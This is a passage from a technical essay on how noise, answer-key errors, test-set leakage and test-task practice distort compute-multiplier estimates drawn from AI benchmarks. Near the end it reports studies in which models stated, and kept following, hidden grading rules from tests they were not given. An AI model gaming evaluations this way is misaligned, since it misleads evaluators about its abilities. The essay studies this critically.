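The last column shows the typical spread in estimated multipliers across ten such tests that all have the same true multiplier. Noise alone can make the largest estimate 50 times the smallest near the floor, but it produces less than a twofold spread in the middle of the curve.

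The curve is equally flat at 28% and 97%, but scores are noisier near the floor, where guessing adds luck to most answers. The formula also understates the uncertainty there. One standard error below 28% is 24.8%, which is worse than guessing, so it doesn't match any amount of compute on the baseline curve. The ordinary average of several noisy multipliers is also too high, because an error that doubles a multiplier raises the average more than an error that halves it lowers the average. A geometric mean avoids this.

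A test with 800 questions would halve the standard errors, but it would not reduce the variation between training runs or the error in the baseline curve, which the table treats as exactly known.

### Ceilings and wrong answer keys

Real curves may be flatter near the maximum score than the one in the example. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives a curve from the way loss falls with compute. Suppose an answer contains T tokens and the model gets each one right with probability e^−L, where L is the part of the loss that better training could remove. Accuracy is then e^−LT, and the error rate is about LT when LT is small. Halving a small error rate therefore requires halving L, which takes about 90 times as much training compute according to published scaling results.

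If the example test followed this rule, one standard error at 97% would correspond to a factor of about 14 instead of 1.6. Under the same rule, a gain from 96% to 98% could correspond to a multiplier of 90, though the derivation is idealised because it treats the tokens as independent.

Mistakes in the answer key make this worse by lowering the ceiling. If 6 of the 200 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A researcher who assumes a ceiling of 100% would place a score of 96% at 27 times the compute of the curve's midpoint, but with the true ceiling it belongs at 135 times. On the true curve, one standard error at that score is a factor of 5 in compute, and a score one standard error higher would be above the ceiling, where the multiplier is undefined. Adding questions would not help if the key still had the same share of wrong answers.

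Fogelson and colleagues also prove that two developers' results eventually converge on any score with an upper limit, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. The logarithm of the error rate has no such limit, so it can still separate models with nearly identical percentage scores. But it is useful only if the remaining errors are the models' own rather than mistakes in the answer key.

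### Eight tests of one pair of methods

A diffusion language model starts with hidden words and fills them in, often out of order, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, compared the two kinds at five compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. They started with eleven benchmarks and dropped three:

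- **COPA** has only 100 questions, which gave each score a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with at most 2 on the other tests. It would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance in an average of nine benchmarks.
- **WinoGrande** scores stayed at the level of guessing. The average was 50.8% at the largest budget, on a test where guessing gives 50%.
- **BoolQ** scores fell as compute rose, so the multiplier formula does not work.

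If tenfold compute raised a baseline's COPA score by 10 points, a change of one standard error in that score would change the multiplier by a factor of 3. WinoGrande was useless at the scale tested here, but Apple's researchers could calculate multipliers for it in the BETR experiments, where models with about 7 billion parameters scored around 70%.

The remaining eight tests still vary greatly in how well they measure compute. The next table gives estimates of how many times less compute an ordinary model needs to match the basic diffusion model trained with 10^20 FLOP. The estimates are based on Wang and colleagues' published scores, with the straight-line formula applied to the ordinary models' scores at the smallest and largest budgets.

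| Test | Ordinary model's gain from 17 times the compute (points) | Effect of a one-point error (factor) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 14.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SciQ | 12.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.2 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| PIQA | 6.6 | 1.5 | 17 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 6.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 11 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1.3 | 8.7 | 32 |

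The largest multiplier is 25 times the smallest, and the standard deviation is about 0.5 orders of magnitude, as wide as the spreads in the BETR experiments. But the highest multiplier, 32 on SIQA, is unreliable. The ordinary model beat the diffusion model there by only 1.6 points, and a lead one point smaller would reduce the multiplier to under 4. The gap between LAMBADA and PIQA is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. However, Wang and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so we cannot tell from their results how much these scores would vary between training runs.

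### Erratic scores on MMLU

The MMLU scores in the BETR experiments were erratic partly because some models scored near the floor. Among the 7-billion-parameter models trained on text selected for a single benchmark, those targeting LAMBADA, PIQA and Winogrande scored 26 to 28% on MMLU, where guessing among the four choices would score about 25%. In the example above, a score in that range would be almost useless for calculating a multiplier.

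*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that accuracy changed smoothly with loss once models no longer had to answer with a letter. The irregularity therefore came largely from the answer format. A model may be able to identify the more plausible answer before it can reliably give the matching letter. The two formats ranked models similarly, but models trained with more than 10^21 FLOP usually scored lower in the format without letters.

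### Trend lines through a few models

Extending a trend from a short period to a full year also magnifies errors in compute. If compute falls by a factor of f over m months, the yearly rate is f^(12/m). A twofold error in one model's compute changes the yearly rate by a factor of about 3 if the trend covers seven months, and 4,096 if it covers one.

The highest rate in MIRI's analysis, about 30,000 times a year, came from six models released within seven months. Over that period, the line fitted to them implies that the compute needed fell by at most about 400 times, which is already hard to believe. Epoch AI describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that difference monthly gives a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million times a year. xAI and OpenAI had chosen to use different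 amounts of compute, and fitting a line through their two models counts that difference as a month of progress.

### Multipliers that grow with compute

Benchmarks can also disagree without any random error if researchers measure them at different scales. Suppose the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove, falls as C^−b for the old method and as C^−a for the new one. Setting the two losses equal shows that the multiplier is

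k × C^(a/b − 1),

where C is the new method's compute and k is a constant. If the new method improves faster with compute, a is larger than b and the multiplier keeps growing.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated a at 0.093 for modern Transformers and b at 0.067 for LSTMs. With these exponents, the multiplier grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. In the first version of their paper, they estimated the Transformer's advantage as 6.3 times at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. They later revised these figures to 7.9 and 29.

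Suppose an easy benchmark can distinguish only between models trained with around 10^15 FLOP, because models trained with more compute all get full marks, and a harder one is informative only at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The easy benchmark would show a multiplier of 6.3 and the harder one a multiplier of 26, even if the Transformer helped equally with both skills. Reporting every multiplier at the same compute would remove this difference, but a single benchmark often works over only part of that range of compute.

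Many improvements, however, give a nearly constant gain as compute grows. The exponents for the modern Transformer and a version with several of its 2017 features restored were 0.093 and 0.089, so the multiplier between them grows by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. The gain from a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, was also nearly constant.

Another large gain that depends on scale came from changing how compute is divided between model size and training text. An influential 2020 formula put too much of any extra compute into larger models, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the benefit of this correction first shrinks and then grows as compute increases. In the first version of their paper, the correction and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers together accounted for 91% of the total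 gain at 2025 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 3,360-fold total gain up to 2023 is an extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the estimates extend to 10^23. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25%, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, their estimate of the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The multipliers of 6.3 and 26 are much more reliable because both come from within or close to the range of the experiments.

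### Too few tasks

Even precise multipliers can give an unreliable average if they come from only a handful of tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. Each model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. The multiplier is the computing time a human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. This covers compute spent on experiments, not on training the AI model, but the statistical problem is the same.

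The benchmark has eight tasks, and each model attempted most of them six times. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which refused one task, had the highest multiplier at 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and more attempts at the same tasks would barely narrow the interval.

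The width of that interval implies a standard deviation across tasks of roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude, similar to the spread in the BETR experiments. With that much variation, an average over seven tasks has a standard error of about a factor of 1.4, and reducing it to 1.25 would take about 17 tasks. Comparisons between models are more reliable than any one model's multiplier, because an unusually favourable set of tasks tends to raise all the models' multipliers together.

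TasteVal also has a floor and a ceiling. Every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier on that task, and a run gets no extra credit for beating the expert's best result. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce the problem by comparing older models with GPT-4 and newer models with Opus 5.0 or the expert, then linking the comparisons.

The choice of measure also affects how fast progress appears. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Flat curves could produce this difference, because if an expert's score barely improves late in a run, a slightly better model can match it with far less compute.

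### Ways to reduce the error

One remedy is to measure loss on the correct answers and then convert it to accuracy, as Apple's researchers did. Loss changes when a model becomes a little more confident in the right answer, even if it still chooses a wrong one, so it is informative near the floor. Converting loss to accuracy still has the same problem near the ceiling.

Multipliers based on loss also depend on how the loss is scored. Wang and colleagues scored their basic diffusion model with the usual approximation, which measures loss as if the model filled in words in a random order. By that measure, it needed 17.8 times as much compute as an ordinary model. When they scored the same model using the order in which it actually fills in words, the figure fell to 12.8. The straight-line calculation for the average of the eight tests gives only about 3.5. Loss on general text can therefore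 be precise without predicting the multiplier on a particular set of benchmarks.

Researchers can also screen benchmarks before calculating multipliers. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al., 2025) compares how far apart a benchmark places different models with how much one model's score fluctuates late in training. Wang and colleagues used a simpler check, keeping benchmarks on which the average score rose with compute by much more than its standard error. They averaged over all ten kinds of model, so the check did not favour a particular method. SIQA passed, but its slope is too shallow to give a useful multiplier for one pair of models. A stricter screen would divide the error by the slope and drop any benchmark on which the result exceeds a chosen limit.

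Resampling can show how much uncertainty remains. A researcher repeatedly draws a new sample from the original results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the multiplier each time. Apple's researchers drew 4,000 such samples of their training runs for each fitted curve. Jaffe and Sherburn drew 1,000, choosing tasks first and then runs within each task. Resampling only the runs estimates how precisely a benchmark's multiplier is known, while resampling the tasks too also estimates how much an average would change with different tasks.

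Resampling cannot detect a wrong assumption about the curve. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents had 95% intervals of at most ±0.001, yet plausible changes in the exponents altered the extrapolated total by a factor of more than 70. Wang and colleagues avoided long extrapolations by calculating their main multipliers at compute levels they had tested. When they later trained models with three times the largest budget, the losses were about 1% higher than their curves predicted. Because loss falls slowly with compute, that 1% corresponds to nearly 20% of the compute. The curves for ordinary and diffusion models were off by similar amounts, so the predicted gap between them was still accurate.

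### Spreads that exceed the noise

The BETR spread is too large to be noise. On PIQA, the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.44 points, and ten times as much unfiltered text added 2.5 points, so an error of one standard deviation in a single run is equivalent to changing the amount of text by a factor of about 1.5. The same calculation for Web Questions gives about 1.7. The multipliers on these two tests, 9.7 and 1.3, differ more than sevenfold, and each comes from curves fitted to dozens of models. The two tests ranked in the same order in the second collection of text, although the gap was smaller.

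Noise is also unlikely to explain why the programming score rose and the trivia score fell in the phi experiments. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference between two scores near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, but the gain of 12.1 points is more than twice that. TriviaQA has thousands of questions, so the loss of 14.8 points is far outside sampling error. The exact multipliers are still uncertain.

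Minerva's multiplier is 5 on GSM8K and 1,700 on MATH. This gap would probably also reappear in a repeat measurement, because MATH has thousands of problems, but nearly all of it comes from the flatter baseline on MATH.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning models because their multipliers of about 1 to 100 depend on baseline curves fitted to only a few models each. Yearly rates differ no more between subjects than between score levels on a single index or test, so the differences between subjects do not yet show that some skills improve faster than others.

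## Test questions that leak into training data

If a new model trained on a benchmark's test questions and the older models did not, its compute multiplier on that benchmark will be too high. Repeating the measurement reduces random error but does not correct this bias. Some benchmarks leak much more than others, so leaks can make multipliers differ between benchmarks even when the underlying gains are equal.

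### Routes into the training data

Test questions enter training data most simply through copies on the web. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. Developers try to remove such copies by deleting text that shares long runs of words or characters with a test, but they miss some. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. Its reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

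Paraphrases are harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training example as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for text similar to each question, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test. No single filtering method they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The MBPP figure is high partly because its problems are common programming tasks. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without ever seeing the test.

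*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that solution fragments, online discussions and text generated by other models can also leak answers. Synthetic data adds to this leakage because developers now have models rewrite large numbers of existing problems.

When researchers compare an old model with a new one on an old benchmark, leaks usually favour the new model. The training data of a model trained before the benchmark's release cannot include its questions, but later models may have trained on copies, discussions and rewritten versions of them. Training datasets have also grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, which makes them more likely to include this material.

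### From lost points to an overstated multiplier

Points gained from a leak distort a multiplier as any other error in the score would. Researchers can estimate how many points a leak added by giving the model a new test that is just as hard. If the model scores 8 points lower on the new test and tenfold compute adds 20 points, the leak inflated the original multiplier by a factor of 10^(8/20), or about 2.5. If tenfold compute adds only 3 points, the same drop implies a factor of about 460.

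This calculation assumes that leaks did not raise the baseline models' scores. If leaks added the same number of points to every model's score, their effect would cancel out.

### Copies of MATH in small models

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added the MATH test set, with its 5,000 problems and their solutions, to the pretraining text of small models. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. For each number of copies, they fitted the curve

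loss = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and E is the limit that the loss approaches as compute grows. Without leaks, the estimated limit was 3.594. With a single copy of the test, almost all the models already had a lower loss than that. According to the fitted curve, no amount of clean training could match them, so a multiplier based on loss would be unbounded.

The unbounded multiplier depends on extending a curve fitted to very small models. A loss of 3.594 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of under 3%. Large models that can solve MATH problems probably predict the solutions much better, even without leaks. One copy of the test set was also a much larger share of the training text than it would be for a commercial model. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model in the experiment trained on about 6.9 billion. In the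 15 trillion tokens reported for Llama 3 70B, the test set would have to appear about 2,200 times to make up the same share.

Accuracy, by contrast, stayed near the baseline with up to about 10 copies, then jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, even for models that had trained on 316 copies, because the models had memorized the solutions without learning the mathematics.

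Loss and accuracy give different results because loss is an average over single tokens, while answering a MATH problem means writing a whole solution. Even after a large drop in loss, from 3.6 to 1, the chance of reproducing a memorized 100-token solution is only e^−100. At a loss of 0.01, it is e^−1, or 37%. These figures apply when the model samples each token according to its probabilities. The main experiment always used the most likely token, which makes recall easier, but one wrong token can still lead the model away from the memorized solution.

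Recall can also get easier as the model writes, because each correct token helps it predict the next. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models trained on many copies of the test could predict tokens with enough certainty to reproduce even long solutions. But sampling tokens at random, instead of always taking the most likely one, cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in these models, compared with only about half in models trained on few or no copies.

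### Multiple-choice tests and later training

A leak can help sooner on a multiple-choice test, where the model only has to rank the right option first. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions from seven such tests, repeating some questions more often than others and leaving some out. The table gives accuracy by how many times each question appeared in the training data.

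| Parameters | Never | 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

The model with 350 million parameters scored higher on questions it had seen four times than the largest model did on unseen questions. Since training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used about 21 times as much compute. Seeing each question four times therefore gave a compute multiplier of over 21.

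Leaks into the baseline models' training data can instead make a multiplier too low. Accuracy rose 9.8 points from the smallest model to the largest on unseen questions, but 19.5 points on questions the models had seen four times, because larger models memorize more easily. A baseline curve drawn through the leaked scores would be twice as steep as the clean curve. A technique that added 10 points would have a multiplier of about 14 on the steeper curve, compared with about 180 on the clean one.

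Further training on new text weakens the effect of a leak. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the compute-optimal amount of text, seeing questions 12 times raised its score by 18 points. With 15 times the compute-optimal amount, the gain was too small to detect. In another run, they added the questions early and continued training on new text until even questions repeated 144 times gave no measurable advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models forget leaked questions during training.

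Forgetting also occurs in larger models. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of several tests partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised the model's scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. In *Hubble* (2025), models with 8 billion parameters memorized less when the same leaks were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Smaller models in the same project forgot material that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but remembered material especially well when it appeared only in the last quarter.

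Leaks in post-training are a greater concern because little or no training follows to dilute them. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. They mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 questions into 10,000 post-training examples, basing the rate per question on what they had found in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher than cleanly trained models on the *other* 125 questions. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the cleanly trained model got worse during training.

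The gain extended to questions with no duplicates in the training data, so this kind of leak resembles practice on similar material, and a newly written test in the same format might not detect it. In *Hubble*, by contrast, leaks during pretraining mostly raised scores only on the leaked questions, and the models still failed MMLU questions after training on paraphrases of them.

### Freshly written tests

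The best-known comparison with a new test is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), for which people wrote 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. The new set, GSM1k, matched the original in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predated GSM8K or had trained only on older data did about equally well on both sets.

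The largest drops were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models consistently did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores dropped had learned some arithmetic reasoning. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorized some of it. But this relationship explained only about a third of the variation in the models' ranks. Phi's developers also trained it on large numbers of synthetic exercises, and this practice may have helped more with GSM8K than with GSM1k. Mistral Large showed no drop, although smaller Mistral models did. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models may have seen the old questions too but reason well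 enough to solve the new ones.

A yearly competition supplies new problems, so no one has to write a new version of a benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used MATH-500, a 500-problem sample from MATH, to predict scores on the AIME 2025 competition. Among 90 models, those released after the competition scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is some evidence against a large leak of AIME 2025. It is weaker evidence about MATH-500, which all 90 models could have seen.

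Other evidence suggests that leading models have memorized parts of older tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed a missing multiple-choice option much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to work out from the question, so success suggests memorization, but the experiment does not show how much memorization raised the models' scores.

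### The dispute over Qwen2.5

In 2025, several research groups reported that reinforcement learning improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at mathematics even when the rewards were random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If tenfold compute added 20 points, the random rewards would have a compute multiplier of about 12.

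Wu and colleagues suspected a leak. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC competitions | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

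Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model. These results are strong evidence of a leak. They also show that leakage can differ greatly between tests of similar age, since the models could reproduce hardly any of MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

The role of the random rewards is less certain. Wu and colleagues argue that these rewards helped the model retrieve memorized answers. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. However, those problems were long arithmetic expressions, which need different skills from competition problems. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its starting score.

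A rival explanation is that clipping, a limit on how much each training step can change the model, may have strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping rarely took effect and that removing it often improved the results. *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains from random rewards in models other than Qwen and describes the question as open.

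### Leaks in models from 2026

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found large leaks in some recent pretrained models. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems and reference solutions, including a spelling mistake, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9%, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base only 7%.

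When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3. This correction is deliberately harsh, because a model may be able to solve some of the reproduced questions without having seen them.

The published figures also allow a milder correction, which leaves out the questions ERNIE reproduced. The table compares ERNIE's accuracy on the remaining questions with its original scores.

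| Test | Questions reproduced | Original score | Score on the other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (full set) | 34.6% | 59.2 | 50.2 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 86.5 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.9 | 86.5 | 0.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 74.6 | 74.6 | 0 |

The share of leaked questions does not reliably predict the number of points gained. ERNIE reproduced most of OpenBookQA but gained little from it, apparently because it could answer nearly all the questions anyway. GPQA is harder, so a smaller leak added more points. These estimates may be too low, because the model could have seen some questions it did not reproduce. The reproduced questions may also have been easier or harder than the rest.

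A developer could measure the effect more directly by deliberately adding some test questions to the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes using these questions to estimate how much memorization raises a score, and tests the idea in simulations with the *Hubble* models.

Qin and colleagues repeated two earlier studies on post-trained models. The first used MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of these drops may have occurred because the changed tasks were harder. Qin and colleagues do not report checking for this, as Zhang and colleagues did by timing people on both sets of problems.

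The second study looked for hidden grading rules in what models wrote while working. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that were not in its instructions on 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, while the earlier Kimi-K3 did so on 1. When asked to list its instructions for a harmony exercise, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the vocal ranges used by the hidden test. A capable model might guess some of these rules, since harmony textbooks give similar ranges. Guessing is less likely to explain a result in the original study, where the model kept following a hidden rule after the researchers edited the task to contradict it.

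Qin and colleagues conclude that leakage has worsened sharply. The comparison between the two Kimi models supports this for one developer. The results for pretrained models show that some have severe leaks, but four models from different companies cannot establish a trend.

### How much of the spread leaks can explain

On tests where tenfold compute adds about 20 points, leaks of the size found with GSM1k have a modest effect on estimated multipliers. If a leak added 8 points on one benchmark and nothing on another, two equal multipliers would appear to differ by a factor of 2.5. In the BETR experiments, multipliers within one set of benchmarks differed by up to a factor of 27. Even if the leak affected the benchmark with the highest multiplier, it would account for little more than a quarter of that spread on a logarithmic scale. The BETR researchers' own checks for copied questions changed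 the average score by only a few tenths of a point.

Leaks could explain much more on tests with flat baselines. According to Bordt and colleagues, Llama 3's developers estimated that overlap with the training data might have raised its PIQA score by as much as 8 points. In the BETR experiments, ten times as much unfiltered text added only 2.5 points on that test. At that rate, an 8-point leak would overstate a multiplier by a factor of about 1,600. Llama 3's slope may have been different, but a leak of that size could create a larger spread than the BETR experiments found.

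Leaks are also a bigger problem for yearly rates, because later models have had more time to pick up an old test. If leaks add 8 points over a year on a test where tenfold compute adds 20, a true efficiency gain of 3x per year would appear to be 7.5x. Comparing two models that share pretraining, as some estimates for reasoning training do, removes much of this bias. Leaks in the later training can still bias the comparison, and if Wu and colleagues are right about Qwen2.5, reinforcement learning can also make answers memorized in pretraining easier to retrieve.

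## Giving old and new models the same practice before testing

A model can get better at a benchmark by practising its format or subject, without having seen any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Unlike training on leaked questions, it breaks no rule, and it may teach a real skill. They compare it to runners' altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it, and the paper's remedy is similarly to give every model the same practice before testing it.

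Developers give models practice for tests in several ways. The developers of Qwen 1.5, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instructions with example answers in their pretraining text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data as questions and answers, while Google (for Gemma) and Meta (for Llama 3) chose their mix of text partly by its effect on benchmark scores. The web-page selection in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* is an explicit version of this approach. More recently, the developers of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano added reasoning or instruction examples before post-training, according to *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

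### Old and new models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained between 2021 and mid-2024. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention this kind of practice at about that time. For each benchmark they fitted

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r.

C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, c marks the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing, and α is the slope after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. (In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had 53 models and found leads of about 7 and 17 points.)

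They then fine-tuned every model on the same material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions, or 200 million tokens. Each model went through the material three times, which added at most 0.2% to the text it had already processed.

After this practice, old and new models scored within half a point of each other on both tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the two groups as having the same scaling law on MMLU. The older models caught up because they gained much more from the practice. Some had scored no better than guessing before it and scored well above that level afterward.

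The table gives the gap between newer and older models, in points. Except for GSM8K and MATH, the practice material was the multiple-choice set.

| Test | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
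| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Only the gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH remained statistically significant. The practice material suited those two tests less well, because most of its multiple-choice questions had four options and its mathematics contained few formatted equations. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro questions to four options each, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

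The result holds up under several checks. Moving the dividing date by two months made little difference, and 36 chat models showed the same pattern. The researchers also created the gap on purpose. After one pass of practice, older models scored 8.6 points higher than their unpractised versions on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice removed the lead.

But failing to find a gap doesn't show there is none. In a separate analysis, the newer models' estimated remaining lead on GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a real lead of 6 points is compatible with the data. The MMLU estimate is more precise, at −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9.

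### The lead as a compute multiplier

Converting the original leads into multipliers requires the slope α, which the paper does not report, but slopes from other models allow a rough estimate. In the retrieval experiments by Fang and colleagues, ten times as much compute added about 13 points on MMLU without retrieval, and PaLM gained about 29 points on GSM8K for each tenfold increase. With those slopes, the newer models' lead converts to a multiplier of 3.6 on MMLU and 4.6 on GSM8K. The two are close even though the lead in points was more than twice as large on GSM8K. After practice, both multipliers are below 1.1. If the slope were 20 points on both tests, the multipliers before practice would be 2.3 on MMLU and 9 on GSM8K.

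The paper's figures are enough to calculate a multiplier for practice at the low end of the curve, where models start to score above chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of examples and estimated, for each number, how much pretraining compute a model needed to score above chance. The multiplier is the compute needed without practice divided by the compute needed with it.

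| Practice examples | Compute needed on MMLU (FLOP) | Multiplier | Compute needed on GSM8K (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 1 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 2.3 | – | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 12 | 9.1 × 10^21 | 2.4 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 23 | 4.2 × 10^21 | 5.2 |
| 320,000 | – | – | 1.3 × 10^21 | 17 |

These multipliers are larger partly because they compare no practice with a lot of it, whereas newer models had practised to varying degrees. They also apply only to scores near the floor. Larger old models gained 8.6 and 22.3 points from one pass of practice, which convert to multipliers of only about 4.6 and 6 using the borrowed slopes.

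Practice also made the older models' MMLU scores track compute more closely. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in their scores before practice and 95% after practice on 64,000 examples. Every Pythia model scored no better than chance before practice, but afterward the family followed a curve similar to those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

### The same questions in another format

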